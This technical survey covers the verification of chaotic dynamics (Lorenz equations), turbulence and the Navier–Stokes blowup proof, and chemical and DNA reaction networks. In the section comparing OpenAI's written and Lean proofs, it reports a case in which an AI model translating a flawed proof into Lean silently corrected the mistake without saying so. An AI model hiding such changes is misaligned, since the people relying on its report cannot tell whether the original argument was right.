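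$$\frac{dV}{dt} = -20x^2 - 2y^2 - \tfrac{16}{3}z(z-38).$$

This is positive only inside an egg-shaped region that extends at most 39.3 units from (0, 0, 38). *V* therefore always decreases on the surface of a ball of radius 40 around that point, so no trajectory can leave the ball, which makes it a *trapping region*. A system that starts in the ball never exceeds *z* = 78, however long it runs. The bound is loose, since *z* peaks at around 50 in simulations, but it holds even though the system is chaotic.

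### Proving that the butterfly exists

The ball shows that trajectories stay bounded, but not that they are chaotic. A simulation cannot settle this, because what looks like chaos might be a very long repeating cycle. In *Chaos in the Lorenz equations*, Mischaikow and Mrozek (1995) proved with a computer's help that the equations have chaotic trajectories at one explicit parameter value. But the early computer-assisted proofs covered only trajectories so rare that a randomly chosen starting point has zero probability of being on one. In 1998 Stephen Smale put the full question on a list of 18 problems for the next century.

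Tucker (2002), in *A Rigorous ODE Solver and Smale's 14th Problem*, solved it. The proof looks at the points where a trajectory passes down through the plane *z* = 27. Each such point leads to the next one, which turns the continuous motion into a map on a plane. Tucker then proved three things about this map:

1. Part of the plane is a trapping region for the map. Tucker covered it with small rectangles and followed each one with interval arithmetic until it returned to the plane, splitting it whenever it grew too large. Every piece landed back inside the region.
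2. Small differences grow in certain directions. Each rectangle has a narrow cone of directions attached to it, and the program checked that the map sends every cone inside the cones where it lands. It also calculated how much the map stretches differences in those directions.
3. The stretching spreads small sets over the whole attractor. Trajectories that pass near the origin can go to either wing, which may cut a short line of starting points in two. Tucker showed that a line cut in this way more than doubles in length before it can be cut again. The longer half therefore keeps growing until it reaches across the attractor.

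The program followed each rectangle for only one loop, so it never had to predict beyond the prediction horizon. Every piece landed in a rectangle the program had also checked, so the conclusion holds for any number of loops, by the same induction that proved the three-bit counter safe.

Trajectories that pass very close to the origin can take arbitrarily long to leave, so no step-by-step computation can handle them all. When a rectangle entered a small cube around the origin, the program stopped computing step by step and used formulas Tucker had derived by hand to bound where the rectangle would come out.

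Tucker concluded that the Lorenz equations have a chaotic attractor, and that it persists when their coefficients change slightly. Almost all starting points that lead to the attractor give the same long-run averages.

Tucker's proof depends on a C++ program in which he had found and fixed some bugs. Immler (2018), in *A Verified ODE Solver and the Lorenz Attractor*, wrote a new solver, proved it correct in the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL, and used it to confirm the trapping region, the cones and the amount of stretching. The computation took about 131 hours of processor time, compared with about 30 for Tucker's program on another machine. The verified result assumes the formulas for the cube around the origin, which Immler did not formalise. Immler also did not formalise the final step from the numerical results to the existence of the attractor.

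### Chaos as a finite diagram

Some chaotic maps have an exact discrete description, called *symbolic dynamics*. In the doubling map, each value gets the label 0 if it is in the left half of the range and 1 if it is in the right half. The list of labels is the binary expansion of the starting value. Every finite list of 0s and 1s occurs, and the first *k* labels determine the starting value to within 2^-*k*. For example, 001 repeated forever is the list for 1/7, which the map takes to 2/7, then 4/7, then back to 1/7.

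Other maps forbid some patterns. One multiplies by the golden ratio, about 1.618, instead of 2, and again drops the whole part. We label a number A if it is below 0.618 and B otherwise. Multiplying a B by 1.618 gives a number between 1 and 1.618, and dropping the whole part leaves one below 0.618, so an A always follows a B. Either label can follow an A. A diagram with two states and three arrows therefore describes every possible list of labels.

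As with the lamp's regions, every finite path through this diagram matches a real trajectory. A model checker can use the diagram to prove that the system never visits B twice in a row, even though the system is chaotic and nobody can predict its position far ahead.

Loops around the two wings of the Lorenz attractor give a similar code. Goluskin labels each loop + or − and reports that, at the standard parameters, every periodic trajectory has its own repeating sequence. Some sequences have no matching trajectory, since no periodic trajectory circles one wing forever, for example. For most chaotic systems, there is no simple rule available, like the one for the golden ratio, that covers all the forbidden sequences.

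### Bounds on averages

Engineers often care more about a system's average behaviour than about its exact path. Bounds on averages can be proved without solving the equations, because any smooth function *V* of a bounded state has a rate of change that averages to zero in the long run. Write $\langle\;\rangle$ for a long-run average. For the Lorenz equations, taking *V* to be *x*²/2, *z*, *y*²/2 and *z*²/2 in turn gives

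$$\langle xy\rangle=\langle x^2\rangle,\quad \langle xy\rangle=\tfrac83\langle z\rangle,\quad \langle y^2\rangle=28\langle xy\rangle-\langle xyz\rangle,\quad \langle xyz\rangle=\tfrac83\langle z^2\rangle.$$

A square cannot have a negative average, so

$$0\le\langle (x-y)^2\rangle=\tfrac83\big(27\langle z\rangle-\langle z^2\rangle\big).$$

The average of *z*² is also at least the square of the average of *z*. Together these facts show that the average of *z* is at most 27 on every trajectory.

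For harder quantities, a computer can search for *V*. To prove that a quantity φ has an average of at most *U*, it is enough to find a *V* for which $U-\varphi-dV/dt$ is never negative. Goluskin required this expression to be a sum of squares, as in the search for barrier certificates. This requirement makes the search a *semidefinite program*, an optimisation problem over matrices. Interval arithmetic or exact algebra then ruled out rounding errors.

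The table gives some of the results as multiples of each quantity's value at the centres of the wings, where the system can in principle rest forever:

| Quantity | Average in a chaotic simulation | Largest known average | Proved upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| *z* | 0.872 | 1 | 1 |
| *y*² | 1.128 | 1.162 | 1.163 |
| *x*²*y*² | 2.071 | 2.298 | 2.322 |
| *y*⁴ | 3.625 | 4.146 | 4.184 |

Goluskin bounded 18 such averages. Seven of the upper bounds are exact, and the other eleven are within about 1% of the largest known average. For *y*⁴, the bound fell from 18.8 to 4.18 as the degree of *V* rose from 4 to 10.

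The bounds are less tight for ordinary chaotic trajectories, because they also cover unstable ones that no real system would follow for long. A system balanced exactly at the centre of a wing stays at *z* = 27 forever, but the average of *z* on a chaotic trajectory is about 23.5. Goluskin knew of no way to exclude the unstable trajectories inside the attractor. A bound on the average of *z* does not limit its peaks, so proving that *z* never exceeds some value still requires a trapping region or a barrier certificate.

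A Lyapunov exponent is the average rate at which small differences grow, so Oeri and Goluskin could use the same method to bound the largest exponent of any Lorenz trajectory. Their bound is correct to at least five digits.

### When noise makes statistics computable

A system that can simulate a computer may have long-run statistics that no algorithm can calculate. In *Noise vs computational intractability in dynamics*, Braverman, Grigo and Rojas (2012) call this "Turing chaos" and distinguish it from ordinary chaos, such as the weather. Forecasters may not know whether it will rain on Wednesday, but they can give a fairly accurate range of temperatures for 1 September next year. In Turing chaos, even the equivalent of that range may be uncomputable. Earlier work had found single-variable systems whose rule a computer can evaluate but whose long-run distributions are all uncomputable.

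Braverman and colleagues proved that noise removes this obstacle. Suppose the state stays in a bounded region, and each step moves it to a random point within ε of where the rule sends it. For almost every positive ε, an algorithm can calculate, to any accuracy, each long-run distribution that is not a mixture of others. As with reachability, the noise blurs the digits that could store a computer's memory. The statistics become easier to calculate even though the exact path becomes harder to predict. *Space-bounded Church-Turing thesis and computational tractability of closed systems* (2019) extends the result to some systems with infinitely many dimensions.

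The calculation time depends on the noise. If the system has only one long-run distribution and its rule is quick to compute, the time grows as a power of the accuracy, so each extra digit multiplies the time by a roughly constant factor. With Gaussian noise and a rule that is also easy to integrate, the time grows only as a power of the number of digits. Braverman and colleagues proved this faster result in one dimension and expect it to extend easily to higher dimensions.

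These growth rates omit factors that depend on the system and on ε, and weak noise can make those factors enormous. In the worst case, calculating the statistics of a single variable between 0 and 1 with noise of about 2^-60 is roughly as hard as answering a reachability question for a circuit with 60 flip-flops.

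## Why is turbulence so hard to verify?

The Lorenz equations have only three variables. A turbulent flow is chaotic too, but a faithful simulation of one needs billions of variables or more. The *Navier–Stokes equations* describe such flows. For a fluid that doesn't compress, they are

$$\frac{\partial u}{\partial t} + (u\cdot\nabla)u = -\nabla p + \nu\nabla^2 u + f, \qquad \nabla\cdot u = 0.$$

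Here *u* is the velocity at each point, *p* is the pressure divided by the density, *f* is any external force, and ν is the viscosity, which measures how strongly the fluid resists shearing. The term $(u\cdot\nabla)u$ describes how the flow carries its own momentum along, and it makes the equations nonlinear.

### The cost of resolving every eddy

In a turbulent flow, large swirls, or *eddies*, break up into smaller ones until viscosity turns their motion into heat. The size of the smallest eddies depends on the *Reynolds number*, $\mathrm{Re} = UL/\nu$, where $U$ is a typical speed, $L$ a typical size and $\nu$ the kinematic viscosity. *Butterfly Effects in Turbulence* (Valadão, Aurell and colleagues, 2026) reviews the standard estimate that these eddies are about $L\,\mathrm{Re}^{-3/4}$ across. A grid that resolves them needs $\mathrm{Re}^{3/4}$ points in each direction, or $\mathrm{Re}^{9/4}$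 in total.

| | Water pipe | Airliner wing |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 2 cm across | 5 m front to back |
| Speed | 1 m/s | 250 m/s |
| Reynolds number | 20,000 | 30 million |
| Smallest eddies | 0.012 mm | 0.012 mm |
| Grid points | 5 × 10^9 | 7 × 10^16 |
| Memory for one moment | 150 gigabytes | 2 exabytes |

These are rough figures, and a grid that is fine only where necessary can use far fewer points. Even so, simulating the wing would take more than 100 times the memory of Frontier, the first supercomputer to do 10^18 calculations a second. Finer grids also need shorter time steps, so the total work grows as Re³, and doubling the speed multiplies it by eight.

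All this work produces a single trajectory, not a proof. The pipe simulation has about 20 billion variables, while the largest nonlinear problem in the ARCH-COMP table above has 42.

### Lorenz's finite horizon

For the Lorenz equations, each extra digit of accuracy in the starting state extends a forecast by the same amount. In 1969 Lorenz argued that turbulent flows are harder to predict because their forecast horizon "cannot be lengthened by reducing the amplitude of the initial error" (quoted by Valadão and colleagues).

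The argument starts from how long an eddy takes to turn over. If the largest eddy has size *L* and takes a time *T*, an eddy of size ℓ takes about $T(\ell/L)^{2/3}$, so halving the size multiplies the time by $2^{-2/3}$, or 0.63. Suppose that an error in the smallest eddies spoils those twice as large within one turnover of the larger ones, and so on up to the largest. However small the eddies where the error begins, the total time is at most

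$$T\left(1 + 0.63 + 0.40 + 0.25 + \dots\right) = \frac{T}{1-2^{-2/3}} \approx 2.7\,T.$$

A gust 1 kilometre across with winds of 10 metres per second turns over in about 100 seconds. If forecasters knew every eddy down to a metre, they could predict the gust for about 268 seconds. Knowing every eddy down to a millimetre would add less than 3 seconds.

The sum converges only because smaller eddies turn over faster, and whether they do depends on how the flow distributes its energy across sizes. *Chaotic measures as an alternative to spectral measures for analysing turbulent flow* (2024) explains that Lorenz considered flows whose energy at wavenumber *k* (the inverse of size) is proportional to $k^{-n}$. The turnover time of an eddy of size $\ell$ is then proportional to $\ell^{(3-n)/2}$. In ordinary three-dimensional turbulence, *n* is close to 5/3, so the exponent is 2/3. In weather systems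 thousands of kilometres across, *n* is closer to 3. If *n* were 3 at every size, all eddies would take the same time to turn over and the horizon would have no limit. *Power law error growth in multi-hierarchical chaotic systems* (2019) cites an estimate of 15 days for the intrinsic limit of weather forecasts.

Viscosity also makes the limit less absolute than Lorenz's wording implies. Errors smaller than the smallest eddies grow exponentially, at a rate of about $\sqrt{\mathrm{Re}}/T$, so in principle extra digits still help. For the gust, with a Reynolds number of about 10^9, each extra digit extends the forecast by 0.007 seconds. In practice, random molecular motion disturbs the smallest scales, so no real measurement could keep adding digits.

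Nobody has proved Lorenz's argument for the Navier–Stokes equations, but several kinds of evidence support it. If it is right, the relative growth rate of an error of size δ should be proportional to $1/\delta^2$. *Predictability in the large* says numerical experiments can easily show this scaling. The square of the error would then increase at a steady rate, so even an error that starts near zero would reach full size in a finite time. *Chaotic measures* cites a finding that the predictability of the largest scales does not depend on the Reynolds number.

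*Using analogues to investigate error growth and predictability in turbulence* (2026) revives a method that Lorenz tried on weather records. The method is to find two moments when the flow was nearly the same and track how the flow diverges afterwards. A laboratory record of turbulent velocity showed the stages of error growth that Lorenz expected. The record covers only one dimension of the flow, so two moments that match in the data may differ elsewhere.

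A stronger hypothesis, *spontaneous stochasticity*, is that the outcome remains random even as the noise shrinks to zero and the Reynolds number grows without limit. Eyink and Goldenfeld (2025), in *Beyond chaos*, report that simulations confirm it for particle paths in a flow, but that nobody has seen it directly in a laboratory. *Spontaneous stochasticity in the fluctuating Navier-Stokes equations on a logarithmic lattice* (2025) notes that nobody had tested it for the full three-dimensional equations, even numerically, and studies a simplified version.

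### Fitted models and how engineers check them

Most engineering simulations avoid computing small eddies by calculating only averages. But the averaged equations are incomplete, because the momentum that a flow carries depends on the square of its velocity. If the velocity alternates between 8 and 12, its average is 10, but the average of its square is 104, not 100. Engineers estimate the missing 4 with an extra formula, called a *closure*. A common closure, the k–ε model, has five constants that its developers fitted to simple flows, so a program can solve the averaged equations perfectly and still give the wrong drag for a wing.

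Engineers often check the program itself with *manufactured solutions*. They pick a formula for the flow, substitute it into the equations and treat what is left over as an external force. The formula is then an exact solution of the equations with that force. If the program's method is second-order accurate, halving the grid spacing should divide its error by about four. If the code contains a mistake, the error usually doesn't shrink at this rate.

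The same pattern gives an estimate of the grid error in a real problem, where nobody knows the exact solution. Suppose three grids, each twice as fine as the last, give a drag of 104, 101 and 100.25. The drag falls by 3 and then by 0.75, a quarter as much. If the changes keep shrinking by that factor, the remaining ones will add up to 0.25, so the estimate for an infinitely fine grid is 100. Engineers commonly multiply the remaining error by a safety factor of 1.25, which gives an uncertainty of about 0.3. The changes might not keep shrinking in the same way, so this is not a guaranteed bound, unlike the error intervals in a reachable-set tool.

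Finally, engineers compare the simulation with an experiment. If the uncertainties are 0.3 for the grid, 1 for the inputs and 1 for the measurement, they combine to about 1.4. If the drag measured in a wind tunnel is 95, those uncertainties are too small to explain the gap, and the closure is a likely cause. Agreement would support the model for similar flows, but it would be weak evidence that the model works for a wing at a much steeper angle.

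In 2000 the US National Renewable Energy Laboratory tested a 10-metre wind turbine in a NASA wind tunnel and invited experts from 18 organisations to predict the results without seeing them. Even in light winds, when air follows the blades smoothly, the predicted power ranged from 25% to 175% of the measured value. In stronger winds, when the flow breaks away from the blades, it ranged from 30% to 275%. Most teams used models much simpler than a Navier–Stokes simulation. A Navier–Stokes simulation from the Risø laboratory in Denmark came much closer to the measurements.

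### A singularity in the equations

Simulation takes for granted that the equations have a well-behaved solution to approximate. For about 90 years, nobody knew whether a smooth three-dimensional flow always stays smooth. The alternative is a *singularity*, where the speed grows without limit in a finite time. In September 2026 the AI company OpenAI released a proof, found by its AI system and checked in Lean, that singularities can occur. OpenAI's *Finite time blowup for Navier–Stokes* proves that, for every positive viscosity, there is a flow with these properties:

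- The fluid fills all of space and starts at rest.
- An external force acts on it. The force is smooth at all times, including the moment of the singularity, and is zero outside a bounded region and a bounded period.
- The motion stays within a bounded region, and its kinetic energy stays bounded.
- The velocity is smooth until time 1, when the highest speed becomes unbounded.

A second version covers a flow that is periodic in space. These results are alternatives C and D in the Clay Mathematics Institute's statement of its million-dollar problem. *NavierStokesAndEuler*, OpenAI's online collection of Lean proofs, contains both.

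As with manufactured solutions, any incompressible flow satisfies the equations if we define the force as whatever is left over. The hard part is to keep that force smooth while the velocity blows up. OpenAI's flow is a vortex in which fluid spirals inwards and escapes along the axis. When a time τ remains, the core has a radius of about $\tau^{1/2}$, a height of about $\tau^{1/2-h}$ and a speed of about $\tau^{-1/2-h}$, where *h* is a fixed number below 1/100. Its energy is proportional to its volume times the square of its speed, or

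$$\tau^{3/2-h}\times\tau^{-1-2h} = \tau^{1/2-3h},$$

which shrinks to zero even as the speed grows.

This vortex alone would need an infinite force in the ring where it meets the calmer fluid outside. The proof therefore adds rapid ripples there, which draw energy from the vortex. Although the ripples' velocities average to zero around the ring, they still carry momentum on average, which cancels the infinite part of the force. Further corrections make the remaining force smooth.

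### What the proof means for ordinary flows

The problem without an external force is still open. In *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?*, the mathematician Luis Silvestre tells Howlett that "the most important problem is unsolved". Diego Córdoba, who developed the approach of building a special force with Luis Martínez-Zoroa, told Howlett that including a force makes sense because all known fluids are subject to one.

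The force in the proof is unlike gravity, though. *Regularity of asymptotically axisymmetric solutions to the 3D Navier-Stokes equations* (Constantin, Ignatova and Vicol, 2026) covers every flow that shares two features with OpenAI's vortex. The flow's angular average obeys the same growth limits, and its core is exactly symmetric about its axis. The paper proves that if the force and its first two derivatives stay bounded, the force can neither vanish near the singularity nor be *analytic* there. An analytic function, such as a constant or a sine wave, is determined everywhere by its values in any small region. An analytic force would make the velocity analytic too, so the symmetry of the core would extend to the whole flow, and the paper shows that such symmetric flows stay smooth. *Regularity of asymptotically axisymmetric Navier-Stokes flows* (Ingimarson, Kukavica and Xu, 2026) rules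 out some non-analytic forces too. A flow without these two features could still develop a singularity with no force.

*Density of Forces Producing Navier–Stokes Blowup* (Cao, Chi and Nie, 2026) proves that close to every smooth flow there is another that starts with the same velocity but develops a singularity under a different force. The proof adds a shrunken copy of OpenAI's vortex. A copy 100 times smaller needs a force a million times stronger, but the force acts in a millionth of the volume for a ten-thousandth of the time. By one standard measure, which combines strength, volume and duration, the added force is ten times smaller. By stricter measures that also count how sharply the force varies, sufficiently small forces cannot produce a singularity in a fluid that starts at rest. Whether a smooth flow is robust therefore depends on how we measure a disturbance.

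As OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) points out, a real fluid cannot reach infinite speed, so the equations would stop describing it near a singularity. The result means that no theorem can guarantee a smooth solution for every smooth force, so a proof about a particular forced flow may have to establish smoothness separately. It does not show that any existing flow simulation is wrong. In 2007, Chernyshenko, Constantin, Robinson and Titi showed that a sufficiently accurate simulation can be used to prove that a smooth solution exists nearby for the period it covers, but at high Reynolds numbers the accuracy required is far beyond current simulations.

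### Does the written proof match the Lean proof?

OpenAI published both a written proof and a Lean proof. In *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) accept that the Lean proof shows the theorem is correct. But they object that it does not follow the written argument, so it cannot show that the written argument is correct.

Bastounis and colleagues illustrate the problem with a wrong proof that $x^3-x^2-x+1$ is never negative when *x* is at least −1. The proof factorises the expression as $(x-1)(x+1)^2$ instead of $(x-1)^2(x+1)$. An AI model asked to translate it into Lean corrected the mistake without mentioning it and returned a valid proof. In OpenAI's work, one written lemma bounds a function's derivatives using four additional derivatives of the input, while the closest Lean result needs five. The written and Lean proofs also use different calculations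 to bound the effect of pressure, and they get different bounds. Bastounis and colleagues do not claim that either written step is wrong.

The difference doesn't matter to anyone who needs only the final theorem, but it does to mathematicians who build on the details. Constantin and colleagues, for example, took two features of the vortex from the written paper and say they have not verified the vortex's construction. Their own theorem is correct either way, but whether it applies to OpenAI's vortex depends on those two features.

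### Flows that compute

In 2021 Cardona, Miranda, Peralta-Salas and Presas constructed a flow without viscosity in which the path of a fluid particle simulates a Turing machine. Although the flow is steady, no algorithm can decide, for every starting point, whether the particle ever enters a certain region, as with the piecewise affine maps.

Their flow fills a curved three-dimensional space whose geometry they chose for the purpose. A later version in ordinary space has infinite energy, and a 2025 construction with viscosity again uses specially designed spaces. In all these flows, the velocity at each point never changes, so only the particle paths are hard to predict. The flows also need unlimited precision, like the tape encodings described earlier.

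Terence Tao has suggested that a computing fluid might also produce a singularity. In a discussion among Lean users, Taucher and Rute (2025) describe the idea as a machine made of fluid that builds a smaller copy of itself and transfers all its energy to the copy, which then does the same. OpenAI's vortex does not work this way.

### Bounds on friction and heat

As with the Lorenz equations, the averages of a turbulent flow are easier to bound than its exact path is to predict. Suppose a fluid fills the gap *h* between two parallel plates, one of which slides past the other at speed *U*. Let ε be the long-run average rate at which a kilogram of fluid turns motion into heat. In the 1990s Charles Doering and Peter Constantin found a way to bound ε:

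1. Choose any steady profile φ(*z*) that matches the speed of each plate, where *z* is the distance from one of them, and let *v* be the difference between the true velocity and this profile.
2. Check that the total of $\tfrac{\nu}{2}|\nabla v|^2 + \varphi' v_x v_z$ over the fluid is never negative, for any incompressible *v* that vanishes at the plates.
3. If the profile passes, the energy balance gives $\varepsilon \le \frac{\nu}{h}\int_0^h \varphi'(z)^2\,dz$.

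This is the earlier method for bounding averages, with the kinetic energy of *v* as the function *V*. A profile that changes only in thin layers next to the plates passes if each layer's thickness is a small enough multiple of ν/*U*. The viscosity then cancels, leaving a bound of the form $\varepsilon \le C\,U^3/h$. As Eyink and Goldenfeld recount, G. I. Taylor had proposed a law of the same form for turbulence in 1935, but he did not prove it.

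Plasting and Kerswell reduced *C* to about 0.0086 for high Reynolds numbers in 2003. Standard fits to experiments give about 0.0008 when *Uh*/ν is 10,000 and 0.0005 when it is 100,000, so the bound is 10 to 17 times the experimental values. The proof also works for the generalised solutions that Jean Leray constructed in 1934, which need not be smooth, so the bound would hold even if this flow developed a singularity.

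Similar proofs limit how much heat a fluid can carry upwards when its container is hot at the bottom and cold at the top. The *Rayleigh number*, Ra, measures how strongly the heating drives the flow. At high Ra, the heat flow is at most about $0.026\sqrt{\mathrm{Ra}}$ times what conduction alone would carry. Experiments with cold helium gas fit $0.124\,\mathrm{Ra}^{0.309}$:

| Rayleigh number | Proved upper bound | Fit to measurements |
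|---|---|---|
| 10^8 | 260 | 37 |
| 10^12 | 26,000 | 630 |
| 10^16 | 2.6 million | 11,000 |

In 1962 Robert Kraichnan predicted that at extreme Rayleigh numbers (Ra) the heat flow would begin to grow almost as fast as the square root of Ra, so the gap would widen more slowly. Experimenters disagree about whether they have seen this.

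## Why are chemical systems hard to verify, and which ones can be?

When a beaker is well stirred, chemists can ignore where each molecule is and need only a list of reactions and the amount of each substance. This removes the large interfaces that make a fluid hard to divide into parts. Chemists use three mathematical descriptions of such a list, and these can give different answers to the same question.

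### One network, three descriptions

Take three kinds of molecule, X, Y and B (for "blank"), with four reactions:

- X + Y → X + B
- X + Y → Y + B
- X + B → X + X
- Y + B → Y + Y

When an X meets a Y, one of them turns blank, and a blank turns into whichever of the two it meets next. Computer scientists call this network *approximate majority*, because all the molecules usually become whichever kind was more common at the start. Suppose all four reactions have the same rate constant, and the mixture starts with two X and one Y.

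The simplest description, a *Petri net*, records only the number of molecules of each kind and treats each reaction as a transition. It shows what can happen but not how soon or how often. Here Y can win, because the second reaction can turn both X molecules blank, one after the other, and the Y can then convert both blanks to Y. The molecules can never all turn blank, because every reaction leaves at least one X or Y.

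Adding rates gives a *Markov chain*, in which reactions happen at random moments. In a volume *v*, the chance per unit of time that some X reacts with some Y is proportional to *xy*/*v*, where *x* and *y* are their counts. The probability *P*(*z*) of each state *z* follows the *chemical master equation*,

$$\frac{dP(z)}{dt}=\sum_r \big[\rho_r(z-\nu_r)\,P(z-\nu_r)-\rho_r(z)\,P(z)\big],$$

where $\rho_r$ is the rate of reaction *r* and $\nu_r$ is the change it makes to the counts. There is one such equation for every state. For three molecules, we can find the winner's odds by hand. The first event is equally likely to turn the Y blank, after which X is certain to win, or to turn an X blank. The second case leaves one molecule of each kind, and from there X and Y are equally likely to win. X therefore wins with probability 1/2 + 1/4, or 75%.

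With very many molecules, chemists usually switch to *rate equations* for smooth concentrations. If *x*, *y* and *b* are fractions of the total, then in suitable units

$$\frac{dx}{dt}=x(b-y),\qquad \frac{dy}{dt}=y(b-x),\qquad \frac{db}{dt}=2xy-b(x+y).$$

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives $d(x-y)/dt = b(x-y)$. The difference between *x* and *y* never changes sign, so the initial majority always wins, however small its lead.

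| Description | Can Y win from two X and one Y? | What follows an exact tie? |
|---|---|---|
| Petri net | yes | either can win |
| Markov chain | yes, with probability 25% | each wins half the time |
| Rate equations | no | a third of each kind, forever |

Thomas Kurtz proved in 1970 that the random fractions stay close to the rate equations over any fixed period if the number of molecules *N* is large enough. The typical gap shrinks in proportion to 1/√*N*. Chen and Huang (2026) checked three versions of this theorem in Lean as part of *Ripple*, a collection of proofs about chemical computing. The theorem does not cover unlimited time. For example, when X and Y start in equal numbers, chance creates an imbalance of about 1/√*N*, which then grows exponentially at a rate of about 1/3. With a million molecules, the tie therefore breaks after roughly 20 units of time, although under the rate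 equations it would last forever.

### What can happen and what is likely

Reachability is decidable for Petri nets even if the counts can grow without limit. Ernst Mayr published an algorithm in 1981, but *The Reachability Problem for Petri Nets is Not Primitive Recursive* (2021) and *Reachability in Vector Addition Systems is Ackermann-complete* (2021) proved that any algorithm's worst-case running time must grow like the Ackermann function. That function's values at 1, 2, 3 and 4 are 3, 7, 61 and $2^{2^{2^{65536}}}-3$. If the reactions conserve atoms and nothing enters the beaker, the counts stay bounded and the problem is in PSPACE, as it is for digital circuits.

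Deciding whether a particular molecule H can ever appear is easier. Extra molecules never prevent a reaction in this model, so if one state can lead to H, any state with at least as many molecules of each kind can too. An algorithm can work backwards from a single H and keep only the smallest states that lead to it. A theorem about lists of whole numbers guarantees that this search ends, and Chen and Huang's Lean proofs include it.

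For the same reason, a network cannot reliably detect that a molecule is absent, which any computer that stores numbers as molecule counts would need to do. Soloveichik, Cook and colleagues (2008), in *Computation with Finite Stochastic Chemical Reaction Networks*, found a way to do it with a small chance of error. Suppose a program must subtract one from a count of M molecules and go to step *j*, or go to step *k* if there are none left. Two reactions do this, with one S molecule marking the current step:

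- $S_i + M \to S_j$, which is fast;
- $S_i \to S_k$, which is slow and should happen only when no M is left.

If one M remains and the first reaction is 999 times as fast, the program takes the wrong branch once in 1,000 attempts. Over 1,000 such steps, the chance of at least one error is 63%.

Soloveichik and colleagues' solution makes the slow reaction ever slower. That reaction needs a rare helper molecule, and each subtraction adds an extra molecule that makes the helper rarer. When *n* of these extra molecules are present, the chance of an error is roughly proportional to 1/*n*². The sum 1/*n*² + 1/(*n*+1)² + … is about 1/*n*, so starting with enough extra molecules keeps the total chance of an error as small as the designer likes, however long the program runs. One fixed list of reactions can therefore simulate any computer.

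An algorithm can determine whether such a simulation could ever produce the molecule that means "halt", but a yes is uninformative because the simulation might produce it by taking a wrong branch. Whether the molecule is likely to appear depends on whether the simulated program halts, which no algorithm can determine in general.

A chemical network that must reach a correct, unchangeable answer with certainty is much weaker than one that is allowed some error. Cummings, Doty and Soloveichik explain in *Probability 1 computation with chemical reaction networks* that it can decide only *semilinear* questions. These include whether there are more molecules of X than of Y, but not whether the number of X is at least the square of the number of Y. If the answer only has to stop changing eventually, a network can decide even some questions that no ordinary algorithm can, but an observer never knows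 when the answer is final.

Noise makes reachability decidable for robust systems with a bounded state because it blurs the digits that store the tape. Random reactions don't have this effect in the chemical model, because molecule counts are whole numbers, at least 1 apart, and the volume can grow without limit. But storing 100 bits as a single count can take 2^100 molecules, about as many as in 38 tonnes of water.

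### What a list of reactions leaves out

Proofs about a reaction network assume that the list of reactions is complete, and often that the rates are right. Both are hard to establish. *Design of DNA Strand Displacement Reactions* (Jurinović, Mitra and colleagues, 2025) reports that even reactions between designed DNA strands have rates that are hard to predict reliably. A reaction's rate depends exponentially on its energy barrier, so at 25°C an error of one kilocalorie per mole in the barrier changes the predicted rate more than fivefold. A proof can sometimes cover a range of rates, but not if the outcome depends on which of two reactions is faster and their possible rates overlap.

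A missing reaction is more serious, because the model is then no longer an over-approximation and an unsafe mixture can be proved safe. A solution of 1,200 different DNA strands contains 719,400 pairs that might stick together. *A general and scalable DNA nano-chip with a fully localized architecture* warns that unintended binding is likely to become a bigger problem as circuits grow, and favours fixing the components in place so that each can bind only to its intended partners.

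Some limits on a chemical system hold whatever its reaction rates are. *Computing and Bounding Equilibrium Concentrations in Athermic Chemical Systems* (2025) studies a DNA system that should produce an output C only when two inputs are present. The worst unwanted reaction the paper identifies without the inputs turns three separate complexes into two, one of which is C. The paper gives reasons to think this is the worst case but does not prove it.

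We can estimate how much C this reaction would produce if it leaves the number of bonds unchanged. Let *c* be the starting concentration of each complex as a fraction of the water molecules. At equilibrium, the product of the two new concentrations is about *c*³, so each is about *c*^1.5. If *c* is one in a billion, the amount of unwanted C is about 0.003% of the amount of each starting complex. Diluting the solution reduces that percentage further.

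Chaos also occurs in chemistry. In the Belousov–Zhabotinsky reaction, a mixture of bromate, an organic acid and a metal catalyst repeatedly changes colour. In a stirred tank with a steady supply of fresh chemicals, experimenters have found flow rates at which the oscillations become chaotic, so nobody can predict their timing far ahead. But there are still simple bounds on the concentrations. If *T* is the total concentration of bromine atoms, in whatever molecules they occur, and each portion of liquid stays in the tank for an average time τ, then

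$$\frac{dT}{dt}=\frac{T_{\text{in}}-T}{\tau},$$

because reactions rearrange atoms without creating any. If *T* starts below the inflow's concentration $T_{\text{in}}$, it stays below, and so does the concentration of every substance that contains bromine. Any bromine that escapes as vapour only lowers *T*, although the equation assumes that no water evaporates. This argument needs no rate constants and still works if the chemist has overlooked a reaction.

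### How a downstream part slows an upstream one

Suppose a cell makes a protein at a constant rate *k* and breaks it down at a rate δ*Z*, where *Z* is its concentration. The level settles at *k*/δ. An engineer now wants the protein to control another gene, and adds DNA sites that it can bind to, at a total concentration *p*. If half of the sites are occupied when *Z* = *K*, and binding is fast, the bound amount is *pZ*/(*K* + *Z*). If binding also protects the protein from being broken down, the free amount follows

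$$\frac{dZ}{dt}=\frac{k-\delta Z}{1+pK/(K+Z)^2}.$$

The protein reaches the same final level as before, but more slowly. With *p* = 100 and *Z* and *K* both equal to 10, it changes 3.5 times more slowly than without the sites. If the upstream part were an oscillator, its swings could become much smaller.

Del Vecchio, Ninfa and Sontag analysed this effect, called *retroactivity*, in 2008. *Retroactivity in the Context of Modularly Structured Biomolecular Systems* traces the name to electrical loading, which buffer amplifiers prevent. The 2008 analysis proposed biochemical insulators that work on a similar principle. Insulation against binding does not solve everything, because parts of a cell also compete for shared resources, affect the cell's growth and interact in ways that nobody has identified, according to *Modular Composition of Gene Transcription Networks*.

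### Finding a fault in a DNA circuit

DNA circuits can avoid many of these difficulties because their designers choose the sequences. In *strand displacement*, single strands act as signals and double-stranded complexes as gates. A strand first attaches to a gate by a short exposed stretch of 4 to 10 bases. If the next stretch, of more than 20 bases, also matches, the strand pushes out the one already there, and the freed strand can then act on another gate. If it does not match, the incoming strand falls off.

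Lakin, Parker and colleagues (2012), in *Design and analysis of DNA strand displacement devices using probabilistic model checking*, used the model checker PRISM to examine two gates connected in series. The first was meant to convert a signal X₀ into X₁, and the second to convert X₁ into X₂. PRISM found a run that produced X₂ but left some parts of the gates unused and still able to react. Both gates had an internal strand with the same sequence, so a strand released by the first could trigger the second before X₁ existed.

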